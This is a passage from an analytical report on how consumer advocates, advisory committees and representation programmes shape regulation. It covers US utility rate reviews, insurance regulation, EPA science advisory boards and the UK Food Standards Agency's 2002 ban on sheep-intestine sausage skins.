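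The offices are small and have to choose their cases. In 2009 the average one had a budget of $1 million to $2 million and 10 to 15 staff. New Hampshire's advocate told the legislature that the office spent most of its resources on cases that involved important precedents or would be especially costly for customers. To supplement their budgets, advocates in Vermont and the District of Columbia can hire expert witnesses and bill the utility, which then recovers the cost through its prices.

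Public funding exposes consumer advocates to political pressure. Governors appointed the advocate in 15 of the 33 states that Fremeth and colleagues studied, attorneys general in seven, and legislative committees or others in the remaining 11. Katz and Schneider say that the offices' independence is sometimes "more theoretical than actual" and that most advocates have been in political trouble at least occasionally.

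### The Commonwealth Edison case

In 2006 the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked to collect an extra $337 million a year, based on a return on equity of 11.0%. The Citizens Utility Board, which the state legislature had created in 1983 to represent consumers, hired an independent expert, who used a different valuation method and testified that the return should be substantially lower. Staff at the state utility commission recommended 10.19%. The commissioners allowed 10.045% and commented in their ruling on the value of the board's approach, although they did not adopt its exact figure. The board also disputed many of the company's expenses, and the commission accepted some of its arguments and rejected others.

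Fremeth and colleagues use this case to illustrate how an advocate can influence a decision, but how much the board contributed is uncertain. The commission allowed 0.955 percentage points less than the company wanted, and its staff had already recommended 0.81 points of that cut. Unless the board's evidence also influenced the staff, the board can have caused at most the other 0.145 points, worth about $1.5 million a year for every billion dollars of shareholders' capital. The board is also an unusual public advocate, since it is a nonprofit that relies largely on donations.

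### Evidence from 1,349 rate reviews

Because a single case cannot show what a utility commission would have done without a consumer advocate, Fremeth and colleagues compared states with and without one. They collected all 1,349 major rate reviews of US electric utilities from 1980 to 2007, covering 186 companies. By 2007, 33 states had created an advocate by law.

Companies usually choose when to ask for a review. If they hold back when they expect a low return, the reviews that take place will make commissions look more generous than they are. Fremeth and colleagues estimated how likely each company was to have a review in each year and used that estimate to correct the comparison of returns. Returns in states with an advocate were 0.33 percentage points lower before the correction and, for the average company, 0.45 points lower after it.

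| Outcome | Difference in states with an advocate |
|---|---|
| Chance that a company has a rate review in a given year | 14 percentage points lower |
| Allowed return on equity | 0.45 percentage points lower |
| Operating income of the average company | $7.9 million a year (3.7%) lower |
| Average household bill, because of the lower return | $6.12 a year lower |
| Average household bill, because businesses pay a larger share | $42 a year (3.6%) lower |

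The difference in returns was larger, at 0.59 points, where one company supplied a whole state. That fits the idea that small offices concentrate on the cases where they can save customers the most.

These figures don't include any further savings on bills from advocates persuading commissions to reject wasteful investments, because Fremeth and colleagues had no data on whether this happened.

### Did the advocates cause the difference?

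States that create an advocate may differ from others in ways that also affect returns. For example, voters angry about electricity prices might push their state both to set up an advocate and to appoint tougher commissioners. Fremeth and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing each state with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between states. They also adjusted for changes in interest rates, party control, and the commission's staff and experience.

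To deal with what remained, they used an instrumental variable, something that makes a state more likely to have an advocate but has no other connection with the returns its commission allows. They chose whether the state had an ombudsman, as twenty did. An ombudsman investigates citizens' complaints about government and takes no part in rate reviews. Estimated this way, returns were 0.83 points lower in states with an advocate.

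The larger figure is open to doubt. Fremeth and colleagues used ombudsmen as an instrument for advocates, expecting the two to go together because both reflect pro-consumer feeling in a state. But that feeling could also influence the commissioners directly, which would leave the estimate confounded.

The study has other weaknesses. Sixteen of the 33 states already had an advocate when the data began, so the comparison over time rests on the other 17, most of which created theirs in the early 1980s. Allowed returns have fallen nationally since the mid-1980s, and the model may credit advocates with some of that decline because it adjusts for interest rates but does not compare states within the same year. The data also record only whether a state had an advocate, not whether the advocate took part in a particular review. Fremeth and colleagues say data on participation would give a more accurate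 answer.

Even so, in every version of the analysis, returns were lower where there was an advocate, and the legal duty to answer the advocate's evidence is a plausible reason. Advocates probably reduce returns, but 0.45 points is only a rough estimate of how much.

The result on household bills is weaker. It depends on just three states that created an advocate between 1990 and 2007: Tennessee, California and Wyoming. California's 1996 law opening its electricity market also ordered a price cut of at least 10% for households and small businesses. The model adjusts for deregulation in general, but that may not capture the effect of this price cut.

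Fremeth and colleagues also warn against assuming that advocates would have the same effect abroad. Britain gave its consumer bodies substantial resources and procedural rights, but its regulators had much weaker duties to give reasons and did not have to take account of those bodies' claims in their final decisions.

### Is a lower return a better decision?

A lower return is evidence that the advocate had influence, but it doesn't necessarily mean the public is better off. If the return is too low to attract investors, the company may put off repairs, and its customers will eventually have power outages. Whether lowering the return is good depends on how high it was before.

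A newer study by Dunkle Werner and Jarvis examined four decades of rate reviews for electricity and gas companies and compared allowed returns with several estimates of what investors required. They found that returns over the past three decades were one to five percentage points too high, costing consumers about $7 billion a year, with a range of $3–11 billion depending on the method. If they are right, a cut of 0.45 points moves returns in the right direction but leaves most of the excess in place, even though most states have an advocate.

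Dunkle Werner and Jarvis do not estimate the effect of advocates, but their findings cast doubt on whether the drop in rate reviews in states with advocates is good for consumers. They find that companies wait longer to ask for a new review when their existing return is favourable, so allowed returns rise quickly when the cost of capital goes up and fall slowly when it goes down. Fremeth and colleagues interpret the drop in reviews as a sign that companies postpone price increases or control their costs better. When interest rates are falling, however, a company that avoids a review also keeps an old, generous return. Advocates can ask a commission to open a review, but they rarely succeed because it is hard to prove that a company is earning too much.

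Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also found that commissions approved lower returns when the parties fully litigated a case. This correlation may not be causal, because stricter commissions may be less willing to accept a settlement. If litigation does help, advocates may be losing some of their influence. Katz and Schneider, who interviewed ten current and former advocates, report that the work has shifted from formal hearings towards working groups, task forces and legislative debates, where the commission may have no duty to answer evidence.

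It has also become less clear whom an advocate should represent. Most have a mandate to speak for all customers, but lowering households' bills can raise factories' bills. Households also disagree with one another, since those with solar panels often want more financial support for them, and those without panels may have to pay for it. Katz and Schneider say many advocates listen to both sides but give more weight to low-income customers, who have nobody else to speak for them. This choice is defensible, but officials make it on the public's behalf.

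### Travel money for consumer representatives

Insurance regulators face similar problems, and in many states they review premiums much as utility commissions review electricity prices. *Regulating Insurance as a Public Utility* (2026) argues that they can review premiums well and should refuse more increases. In *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs*, Schwarcz (2014) used insurance to compare two ways to strengthen consumer representation. One is "proxy advocacy", in which a government office argues for consumers, as in utility regulation. The other supports private groups, for example by giving them seats on a panel or repaying their costs.

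The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together state regulators and drafts model laws for states to adopt, has had consumer representatives since 1992. It pays for some of them to travel to its meetings, and the others pay their own way. Insurance Journal (2011) reported 18 funded and 10 unfunded representatives for 2012. NAIC (2026) named 43 for 2026, 23 of them funded.

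Travel funding pays for little of the consumer representatives' working time. In PropertyCasualty360's *Consumer Rep Complains He's Outgunned by Insurers* (2009), the representative Birny Birnbaum put the association's total budget for consumer participation at $120,000, less than the salary of one industry lobbyist. Schwarcz, then also a funded representative, added that most of his colleagues had other jobs and could do little between meetings. Birnbaum also said that more than a thousand industry representatives took part in the association's work, many of them former regulators, according to PropertyCasualty360's *A Seat at the Table* (2010). These figures come from an advocate, but the association's own count of its consumer representatives leaves little doubt about the imbalance.

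The selection method is also awkward. A board of trustees picks the representatives, and in 2008 its chair was Sean Dilweg, Wisconsin's insurance commissioner. Insurance Journal (2009) reported that the representatives later gave him an award for consumer advocacy because he had worked to expand their role. He may well have earned it, but people who owe their places to a regulator have a reason to stay on good terms with regulators.

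Funded representatives still spoke out, however. In 2009, a group of current and former representatives, including Schwarcz, wrote to Congress about plans for health insurance. They urged Congress to use the NAIC as an adviser but leave rule-making to an independent, transparent and publicly accountable agency (Consumer Federation of America, 2009).

Schwarcz found the representatives' role ambiguous, and the influence he describes was in health insurance. The 2010 health care law had required the NAIC to define which expenses insurers could count as medical care under a new rule on how much of each premium they must spend on patients. A few part-time advocates can probably do more with one clear technical task than with an association's whole agenda. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that Schwarcz thought such programmes work best when the representatives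 share a purpose and a focus, and when consumer organisations have both legitimacy and expertise.

The programme still has few consumer representatives in other fields. According to minutes of a 2025 NAIC meeting, its board wanted more applicants who specialise in property and casualty insurance, especially people with experience of homeowners' policies. Birnbaum gave up his role as a consumer representative in 2024 and told ThinkAdvisor that there were better ways to fight unfair practices in insurance than going to NAIC meetings (*Birny Birnbaum Gives Up NAIC Consumer Rep Role*, 2024).

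### A public counsel in Texas

Texas has a permanent state agency for consumer advocacy in insurance, the Office of Public Insurance Counsel. Its staff do this work full time, while most NAIC representatives do it alongside another job. Schwarcz's account of the office, in the book edited by Carpenter and Moss, mentions a ban on "discretionary clauses". These clauses give the insurer discretion to interpret the policy, so a court will usually defer to the insurer when a customer challenges a refused claim. The office also publishes information on what policies cover and how insurers decide whom to accept.

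A rule on discretionary clauses is a good test of an advocate because the clauses are obscure, few customers notice them before making a claim, and insurers have strong reasons to keep them. An office with its own lawyers can find such a clause and build a case against it without waiting for a public outcry. However, Schwarcz's evidence comes from case studies rather than a large sample like the 1,349 reviews available for electricity. It can show how an office contributed to a rule, but not the office's average effect.

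The two kinds of programme can also support each other. Deeia Beck, then the Texas public counsel, was one of the NAIC's funded representatives for 2012 and brought the knowledge of a professional office to a group made up largely of volunteers. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *The Possibility of Preventing Capture*, say Schwarcz saw considerable potential in several of the programmes he studied and thought the two most successful forms could be especially effective together. With both in place, a private group can keep up the pressure if a new governor appoints a weak public counsel.

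### Repaying intervenors in California

In California, private groups can be paid for representing consumers in insurance regulation. Under Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, insurers need the state's approval before changing car or home insurance prices, and anyone may intervene in the proceedings. An intervenor who represents consumers and makes a "substantial contribution" to the decision can recover reasonable fees for lawyers and expert witnesses. When the case concerns an insurer's request to change its prices, that insurer pays these fees.

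This design avoids two weaknesses of the NAIC programme. Officials do not choose in advance who may speak for consumers, and groups can afford to hire experts because they are reimbursed if their intervention succeeds. The requirement to make a contribution also gives groups a reason to bring useful evidence. But groups are paid only after the work is done, so they need enough savings or donors to cover their costs until then, and they bear the loss if officials decide that they contributed too little.

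In practice, one organisation, Consumer Watchdog, has dominated the system. Its founder, Harvey Rosenfield, wrote Proposition 103. The group has challenged insurers' requests to change prices and joined the debate over rules for "pay as you drive" insurance, which links the premium to the distance driven. Schwarcz discusses both its dominance and the risk that it intervenes too often. A group that earns fees by intervening has some reason to contest requests where little is at stake, although the requirement to make a substantial contribution should discourage this.

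In Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of contestability, the threat of a rival keeps the public-interest group honest. California lets any rival group participate and pays it on the same terms, yet Consumer Watchdog still does most of the advocacy. Its experience and cash reserves probably make it hard for newcomers to catch up. Consumer Watchdog may serve consumers well, but if it didn't, a regulator could not count on competition to correct it.

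### The Federal Trade Commission's funding programme

The federal government tried something similar in 1975, when the Magnuson-Moss Act gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) new procedures for making rules against unfair business practices and allowed it to pay outsiders to take part. Applicants had to represent an interest that would otherwise lack adequate representation and that the commission needed to hear to decide fairly. They also had to show that they couldn't afford to participate without help. The commission could spend up to $1 million a year, and no more than a quarter of the money could go to parties the proposed rule would regulate.

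Under the programme, the FTC both proposed the rule and decided which outsiders to pay, before they had contributed anything. California's later system avoided this flaw. Businesses complained that the FTC was using public money to hire supporters for its own proposals. Even if the commission chose fairly, it could not easily prove this, because a consumer group that wanted stricter rules would agree with the staff who had proposed them.

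The programme also depended on the FTC's standing with Congress, which collapsed at the end of the 1970s. The commission had taken on several industries at once, and its proposal to restrict television advertising to children drew particular ridicule. In 1980 Congress curbed the commission's powers and tightened the limits on participation funding. The payments stopped in the early 1980s, and in 1994 Congress repealed the commission's power to make them.

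Federal consumer advocates of the same period, such as the Office of Rail Public Counsel, which represented railway users, did not last long either. In *Perilous Proxies*, Stein (2012) compares them with the state offices and finds that they represented consumers less successfully on prices. Stein concludes that independence from political influence helps state advocates but seems to make federal ones less effective, because it cuts them off from the consumers they represent. Stein looks closely at only three federal offices, too few to establish a general rule.

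By contrast, when Fremeth and colleagues published their study, they knew of no state that had abolished its utility advocate, and several had strengthened theirs. Voters receive an electricity bill every month, which gives state politicians a reason to keep someone who argues for lower prices. The FTC's programme had no comparable public support. Most people never knew it existed, while the businesses that objected to it followed its work closely.

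## Advisory committees at the US Environmental Protection Agency

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses outsiders mainly as advisers. In 2018 it managed 22 advisory committees, according to *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some committees consist of scientists, and others of people who represent industries, states or communities. None can vote on EPA's rules. But EPA can't easily ignore the advice of one seven-member panel on air pollution, because courts closely scrutinize rules that depart from it. Each change of party in the White House since 2017 has brought a fight over who sits on that panel.

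### The rules for federal committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, now the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) chapter, covers most groups of outsiders that advise the federal government. Its main requirements are these:

- The membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and suited to the committee's work.
- Neither the official who appoints the members nor any special interest may inappropriately influence the advice.
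- The committee must announce its meetings and normally hold them in public, and outsiders may attend, speak or send statements.
- The public can inspect the minutes, drafts and other papers, with some exceptions.

These rules open the committee's work to the public but leave the agency in control. A government official must approve every meeting and its agenda, and can end a meeting early. The agency alone decides what to do with the advice. When a committee that advises the president publishes recommendations, the president must tell Congress within a year what action will follow or why none will. The act does not require this of agencies, so by itself it leaves most committees at the level Arnstein called tokenism.

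### The two science boards

Congress created the Science Advisory Board in 1978 to advise EPA on the science behind its major policies. Under several environmental laws, EPA must make a proposed standard or regulation available to the board when it sends the proposal to another agency for review.

The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which dates from 1977, has a narrower job. EPA sets national limits on six common air pollutants, including ozone, lead and fine particles (soot). The committee reviews these limits every five years and recommends changes. Its seven members must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency.

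Members of both boards serve as experts rather than representatives, so they must disclose their finances. The Clean Air Act sets the clean-air committee apart from the other board. When EPA proposes an air quality standard, the Act requires it to summarise the committee's recommendations and explain any important departure from them, as the D.C. Circuit describes in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020).

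### Why clean-air advice carries weight

The duty to explain is enforceable because the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air standards, can reject a poor explanation. In 2006 the committee advised an annual limit on fine particles of 13 to 14 micrograms per cubic metre of air, and EPA chose 15. The committee asked EPA to reconsider. According to Legal Planet's *the importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009), it then publicly questioned whether EPA's head, Stephen Johnson, had fully considered its advice. States and environmental groups sued. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit sent the limit back to EPA because the agency had not adequately explained it, according to EM Magazine (2009).

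The committee could not have enforced its advice alone. It depended on states and environmental groups that had standing to sue and could afford to.

An EPA administrator may disagree with the advisory committee but needs good reasons. The D.C. Circuit (2013) confirmed the duty to explain such disagreement, but it also upheld an ozone limit of 75 parts per billion, although the committee had advised 60 to 70. Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), a law firm commentary, therefore goes too far in calling agreement with the committee "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for a rule to survive in court.

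The later history of the limit on fine particles shows how much can depend on who sits on the committee. EPA lowered the limit to 12 micrograms per cubic meter in 2012 and has reviewed it twice since.

| EPA's decision | Committee's advice | Limit EPA chose | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13–14 | 15 | Court sent it back in 2009 |
| 2020 | Most members: keep 12 | 12 | New administration reopened it in 2021 |
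| 2024 | Most members: 8–10 | 9 | Court upheld it in 2026 |

The committees that advised on the 2020 and 2024 decisions shared only two members. This turnover doesn't prove that the new members caused the stricter 2024 limit, since EPA also had a new administrator and new studies to consider. The 2006 case is better evidence of the committee's influence, because the committee and the administrator disagreed.

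Once a rule is in place, the next administration cannot simply drop it. ELR's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a case summary, records that EPA asked the court to strike down its own 2024 limit and the court left it in force. *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026), an analysis from EELP, a Harvard environmental law programme, describes EPA's request as part of a wider effort to avoid the full process for changing rules. Business groups and 25 states have since asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026). If they fail, EPA can loosen the limit only by writing a new rule and responding to any advice its committee gives. An administrator who wants a looser limit therefore has a strong reason to want a committee that agrees.

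### The bar on scientists with EPA grants

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, the first EPA administrator under President Trump, barred current EPA grant holders from serving on the agency's advisory committees. The policy exempted state, tribal and local governments that received grants. Pruitt argued in a memorandum that grants could create "the appearance or reality of potential interference" with a member's independence. Scientists who sued over the policy alleged that many members received an email asking them to confirm their grants and soon learned that they had lost their seats.

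The concern had some basis, since a scientist who relies on an agency for money may hesitate to criticise it. But the policy addressed only money from EPA and did not exclude employees of regulated companies. It also risked excluding some of the best-qualified candidates, because EPA pays for a lot of environmental research and awards its grants by competition. EPA's earlier, narrower policy let grant holders serve as long as they stayed out of matters related to their own grants.

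In April 2020 the D.C. Circuit ruled that EPA had acted unlawfully because Pruitt's directive and memorandum did not mention EPA's earlier finding that grant holders could give independent advice, or explain why the agency had changed its position. The judges added that EPA could still exclude grant holders if it gave its reasons.

A federal court in New York had already ruled against the policy that February. Its later order stopped EPA from excluding all grant holders but did not require the agency to reopen any committee's membership, according to the National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*. Reilly's *EPA gives up on barring grantees from science advisory panels* (2020) reports that EPA decided not to appeal. By then the policy had shaped appointments for more than two years, and the scientists who had lost their seats did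 not automatically get them back.

### What the auditors found in 2019

Under EPA's handbook, staff should prepare a shortlist of candidates for each committee, with reasons for recommending them, before the administrator makes the final choice. GAO auditors found no such document for 20 people EPA appointed to the two science boards in fiscal year 2018. Managers had instead asked for briefings and chosen from the full list of nominees. EPA replied that the briefings were more thorough and that staff had recorded their evaluations in briefing papers, but it did not give the auditors those papers.

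Between January 2017 and March 2018, the number of academics on the Science Advisory Board fell from 36 of 47 members (77%) to 22 of 44 (50%). Their share had stayed almost the same after the previous change of president, in 2009. EPA said it had reduced the number of academics on purpose because 77% was too much for one group. On another panel, which reviews EPA's own research, academics fell from 11 of 17 members to 3 of 15. The auditors found no notable change at 14 of the 18 committees they compared.

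The auditors also checked the financial disclosure forms of 74 expert members and found that ethics officials had not certified 17 of them. This problem predated the Trump administration, as the government's ethics office had found similar gaps in EPA's forms from 2015. At times in 2017, EPA's own ethics office had the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff.

The audit recorded members' employers but not their advice, so it can't show that the advice got worse. A scientist's employer also doesn't establish whether the scientist is independent or correct, since university scientists may take money from industry and company scientists may be right. The missing shortlists are a more serious finding, because without them outsiders couldn't tell whether the administrator had followed or overruled the staff's recommendations.

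### Two mass dismissals

Later administrations replaced whole boards at once, and each gave a reason.

| Year | Action | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Barred scientists with EPA grants | Make members independent of the agency |
| 2021 | Dismissed and reappointed both boards | Undo the closure of air pollution panels and irregular appointments |
| 2025 | Dismissed both boards | Reverse "politicization" under President Biden |
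| 2026 | Appointed new boards | Get "Gold Standard" scientific advice and give states a stronger voice |

Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, announced the replacement of committee members in March 2021. One of his complaints was that the previous administration had eliminated expert panels on air pollution. In 2018 it had disbanded the group that helped the clean-air committee review the limit on particles. Regan invited former members to reapply, and two of the seven people chosen for the new clean-air committee had served under Trump. A week before naming them, EPA announced that it would reconsider the 2020 decision on fine particles.

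Two unsuccessful candidates, Stanley Young and Louis Anthony Cox, sued. They argued that the new committee was unbalanced because it had no one from industry and its members all agreed with the administrator. They also said that five of the seven members held EPA grants and would approve whatever the agency wanted. Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments in *Young v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). He accepted that the members might well share similar views on regulation, but held that a technical committee is balanced if it covers a suitable range of scientific fields. On the second argument, he considered whether there were general safeguards, such as financial disclosure, rather than whether each member was independent.

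Under this reasoning, neither an industry nor a consumer group can insist on a seat on a committee whose task is technical. Kelly relied partly on a 1989 case in which the consumer group Public Citizen failed to overturn the membership of a since-disbanded federal committee on microbes in food.

The second mass dismissal came within days of President Trump's return to office in January 2025. Guillén (2026) reported in *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board* that James Payne, then EPA's acting head, told the members that the agency needed a "reset" to get advice consistent with its legal obligations. In a later call for nominations, EPA said the purpose was to reverse the boards' politicization. After the dismissal, both boards had no members for more than a year.

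EPA's *Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* (2026) lists the seven people administrator Lee Zeldin appointed in March 2026. Cox, a consultant, is the chair, and Young is a member. The others are a state official from Indiana, another from Texas, an employee of the steelmaker Nucor, an employee of Orion Engineered Carbons, and a doctor from a retina practice. Zeldin said that appointing two state officials would give states a stronger voice. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that none of the seven is an academic researcher, although academics usually hold most of the seats and many were nominated. The new committee will probably advise on the limits for lead, ozone and nitrogen oxides.

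After the ruling against Young and Cox, anyone challenging this committee's balance would probably have to show that its members lack the necessary scientific range, since the absence of academics would not be enough.

The Science Advisory Board changed less. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Science Advisory Board* (2026) lists its 37 new members. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026) counts 21 academics and five people from industry among them. Two of the five work for the chemical company Chemours, and the others work for Dow, ExxonMobil and Corteva. Most of the remaining members are consultants or work for state agencies and water utilities. Academics make up about 57% of the board, more than in 2018 but less than in early 2017.

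The contrast between the two boards fits the idea that administrations care most about advice that matters in court, but two sets of appointments are too few to establish it. Similar disputes have arisen elsewhere at EPA. In July 2026 the Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump EPA stacks science panel with chemical industry insiders* (2026) criticised the appointments to a committee that reviews the risks of chemicals. The fund campaigns for stricter rules, so it is a party to the dispute.

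This record does not establish capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because it shows only that elected administrations chose advisers they expected to agree with. But an industry with the administrator's support can benefit from the power to replace advisers without influencing the advisers themselves.

### Committees that represent interests

Other EPA committees exist to hear from affected groups, and federal ethics rules generally don't apply to the representatives who sit on them. One is the Clean Air Act Advisory Committee, which is separate from the similarly named scientific committee and advises on policy as well as technical questions. During the Young case, EPA said that 17 of this committee's 40 members had ties to industry. Another committee advises on pesticides. For at least one committee of this kind, EPA planned to consider farm workers' organisations, pesticide companies,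 public health groups and state and tribal governments.

An excluded group has a better legal claim to a seat on committees like these. In 2020 a federal court found that a government commission on policing was unlawfully unbalanced because all its members were law enforcement officials. However, the government did not argue that the commission was balanced, so the case may not help groups with a less extreme complaint.

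The membership of interest-based committees can also change quickly when a new administration takes office. GAO found that 23 of the 37 members of the Clean Air Act Advisory Committee left within about 15 months of January 2017, compared with one of 35 in the same period after January 2009. On the pesticide committee, 25 of 40 members left in the 2017 period and none left in the 2009 period.

There is little good evidence on whether these committees change EPA's decisions. The Children's Health Protection Advisory Committee (CHPAC) includes researchers, health workers, company scientists, and state and tribal officials. In a letter to EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin, Former CHPAC members (2026) wrote that the committee had given EPA recommendations more than 100 times and had helped the agency protect children from lead and pesticides. Readers can't tell from the letter what EPA would have done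 without this advice.

EPA's children's health advisory committee has had no members since February 2026, when the last terms ended. EPA had said it would fill the seats by 1 March, but had not done so by the end of September. Yet Borst (2026) reported in *EPA's children's health advisory committee languishes* that the administration had assigned the committee to help with its own children's health strategy. EPA has no general duty to explain why it departs from the committee's advice, so operating without the committee does little to weaken the agency's position in court.

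### Negotiated rulemaking

Negotiated rulemaking gives outsiders a larger role, because they help write the draft rule. Under a 1990 law, an agency planning a rule can identify the interests the rule would affect and invite a representative of each to join a committee, usually of no more than 25 people. Companies, states, unions and environmental groups may take part, along with the agency. If they agree on a text, the agency is expected to use it as the proposed rule as far as the law allows. The public can then comment, and the agency makes the final decision.

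Agreement normally has to be unanimous, so a public-interest group can block it. But if the talks fail, the agency writes the rule itself, so the group's bargaining power depends on what it expects the agency to do alone. Months of negotiation can cost a small group more than writing a comment, but the law lets agencies pay the expenses of members who can't afford to take part and whose interest would otherwise lack adequate representation.

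Supporters expected negotiation to save time and prevent lawsuits, since people who had agreed to a rule would have little reason to attack it. Cary Coglianese tested both claims in a 1997 study of federal negotiated rulemaking. EPA's negotiated rules took nearly three years on average, about as long as its other rules. Opponents challenged six of the 12 in court, a higher rate than for EPA's significant rules overall. Coglianese argued that negotiation creates new things to fight about, such as who gets a seat and whether the final rule matches the agreement.

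Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop negotiated rulemaking, replied that Coglianese had measured the time wrongly and had included rules on which the negotiators never reached full agreement. Harter also argued that the lawsuits against negotiated rules were less serious than ordinary challenges. Coglianese defended the original findings in another article. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin surveyed people who had taken part in EPA rulemaking. Those who had negotiated said they had learned more and were more satisfied with the result than participants in ordinary rulemaking.

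Twelve rules are too few to settle how negotiation affects lawsuits, since two fewer challenges would have cut the rate from a half to a third. Coglianese's results still count against the claim that negotiation reliably saves time or keeps rules out of court. But time and lawsuits are poor measures of capture, because a quick rule that nobody challenges may still favour industry. Satisfaction is also a poor measure, because negotiators can be pleased with a deal that is bad for people who did not take part.

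The procedure can also simply fail. A committee on how companies should report certain chemical by-products met in 2017 and ended without agreement.

### Advisers who can be dismissed at will

Under federal regulations, members of advisory committees "serve at the pleasure of the appointing or inviting authority" unless a law or presidential order provides otherwise. Courts have made EPA explain changes to its appointment policy, but neither the ruling on grant holders nor the Young case limits how many members an administrator may replace at once. An administrator can also leave seats empty. Officials can keep even a full committee from meeting for a time, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act lets them control when it meets.

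An administration has good reason to want control of the clean-air committee, whose advice carries legal weight, but that can't be the only reason. Both parties have also replaced the Science Advisory Board, whose advice EPA has no equivalent duty to answer. Foley Hoag suggests that repeated replacement could lead judges to doubt the boards' objectivity and defer to them less. A committee's support would then be less useful to an administration in court.

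EPA's scientific panel on pesticides is already harder to fill with allies than its clean-air committee. The National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation each nominate six people for the pesticide panel, and the administrator must choose seven of the 12. The reserved seats on the clean-air committee offer much less protection. The law requires a physician, for example, but lets the administrator pick any physician.

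Outside nominations would not stop an administrator from dismissing members or leaving their seats vacant. Congress could address this by setting fixed terms, allowing removal only for misconduct or neglect, and letting the nominating bodies fill a seat that stays empty too long. The Clean Air Act gives the committee's advice legal weight, but largely leaves the choice of advisers to the administrator, whose decisions they are supposed to check.

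## Consumer representation in food-safety agencies

Food-safety agencies have been more willing to give consumers a seat than EPA, whose scientific advisory committee on air pollution has none for them. The UK's Food Standards Agency (FSA) set up a 12-member Consumer Committee. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has a consumer representative on its governing board. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines as well as most food, puts one on most of its advisory committees. The table compares the three using the four questions for telling tokenism from real power.

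| | FSA (UK) | EFSA (EU) | FDA committees (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can consumers see the evidence? | Yes, the board publishes most of it | Mostly, since 2021, apart from confidential parts | Yes, if they sit on the committee |
| Can they speak before the decision? | Yes, in consultations and stakeholder groups | Yes, in public consultations | Yes, and some of them vote |
| Do they get a reasoned reply? | The board debates in public but need not answer each argument | EFSA publishes comments but need not answer each one | FDA need not answer individual members |
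| Can they challenge the result? | In court, mainly on legality and procedure | Rarely, because few consumer groups have standing | Only if they can show standing, which a committee seat does not give them |

### A regulator that decides in public

In 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. The agriculture ministry was responsible for both food safety and promoting farming and food businesses, which gave officials a reason to play down risks. Rothstein (2003), in *Precautionary Bans or Sacrificial Lambs?*, describes the old system as captured and adds that closed decision-making gave outsiders little chance to expose this. The double mandate alone does not prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. In 2000 the government moved food safety to the new Food Standards Agency (FSA), which has no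 formal role in promoting the industry. Its board has up to 12 members, with experience that includes consumer affairs.

The Food Standards Agency's board meets in public, as the agency's standing orders still provide, and publishes much of the material behind its decisions. *Annual Governance Report 2021-2022* (Jebb, 2022) proposed an online system for questions from the public, starting with the March 2023 meeting. In the agency's own surveys, consumer confidence in it rose from 50% in 2000 to 58% in 2001, though a regulator can gain the public's trust without making food safer.

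An open meeting lets consumers hear the board's arguments. It helps them less if officials have already made the important choices, as they had on sausages in 2002.

### The sausage-skin ban

Some British sheep had eaten the feed that gave cattle BSE. Nobody had found BSE in the national flock, but nobody could rule it out, because it was hard to tell apart from scrapie, a common sheep disease. In December 2001 the Food Standards Agency (FSA) invited anyone with an interest to an open meeting, and more than a hundred people came. A group of 12 then met three times to work out what to do.

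Five of the 12 came from the FSA, including its chief executive and chairman. The others were two scientists from government advisory committees, a farmers' representative, an official from a public body for the meat trade, a Welsh government official, and two consumer representatives. Nobody represented the companies that make sausage skins from sheep intestines.

The group had two estimates of the risk from these skins. A team at Imperial College assumed that processing made the intestines ten times less infectious, and estimated that intestines could account for up to a third of people's exposure. The consultancy DNV assumed that processing made them a hundred times less infectious, which reduced their share to about 9%. More than 80% would then come from lymph nodes, which are found throughout the meat. The group chose the higher estimate and recommended a ban on using intestines. In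 June 2002 the board endorsed the recommendation at a public meeting, after less than half an hour of discussion.

The FSA called the ban on sausage skins precautionary, but Rothstein doubts that it was. If DNV was right, a leg of lamb could carry five times as much infection as a 250-gram meal of sausages. The board still did not advise anyone to stop eating lamb. The agency estimated that banning meat from older sheep could cost £115 million in lost sales, while banning the skins would cost £6.5 million. Rothstein suggests that the FSA chose sausage skins because it needed to be seen to act and they were an easy target.

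A ban needed European approval, and the European Commission's scientific committee, which met in private, saw no reason to single out sausage skins. The Commission later proposed banning only the ileum, a part of the small intestine that could be especially infectious. Manufacturers who followed their industry's code already removed it, so the measure probably changed little.

The two consumer representatives were in the group before the decision and could see the evidence, but it is hard to find anything they changed. At least one member from outside the FSA found the risk and cost calculations hard to follow and took much of them on trust. Several members could not explain what a "proportionate" measure was, although the law required the ban to be proportionate. Members also disagreed about their role. One consumer representative thought her job was to present the consumer's view, while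 another outside member said he took part in a personal capacity.

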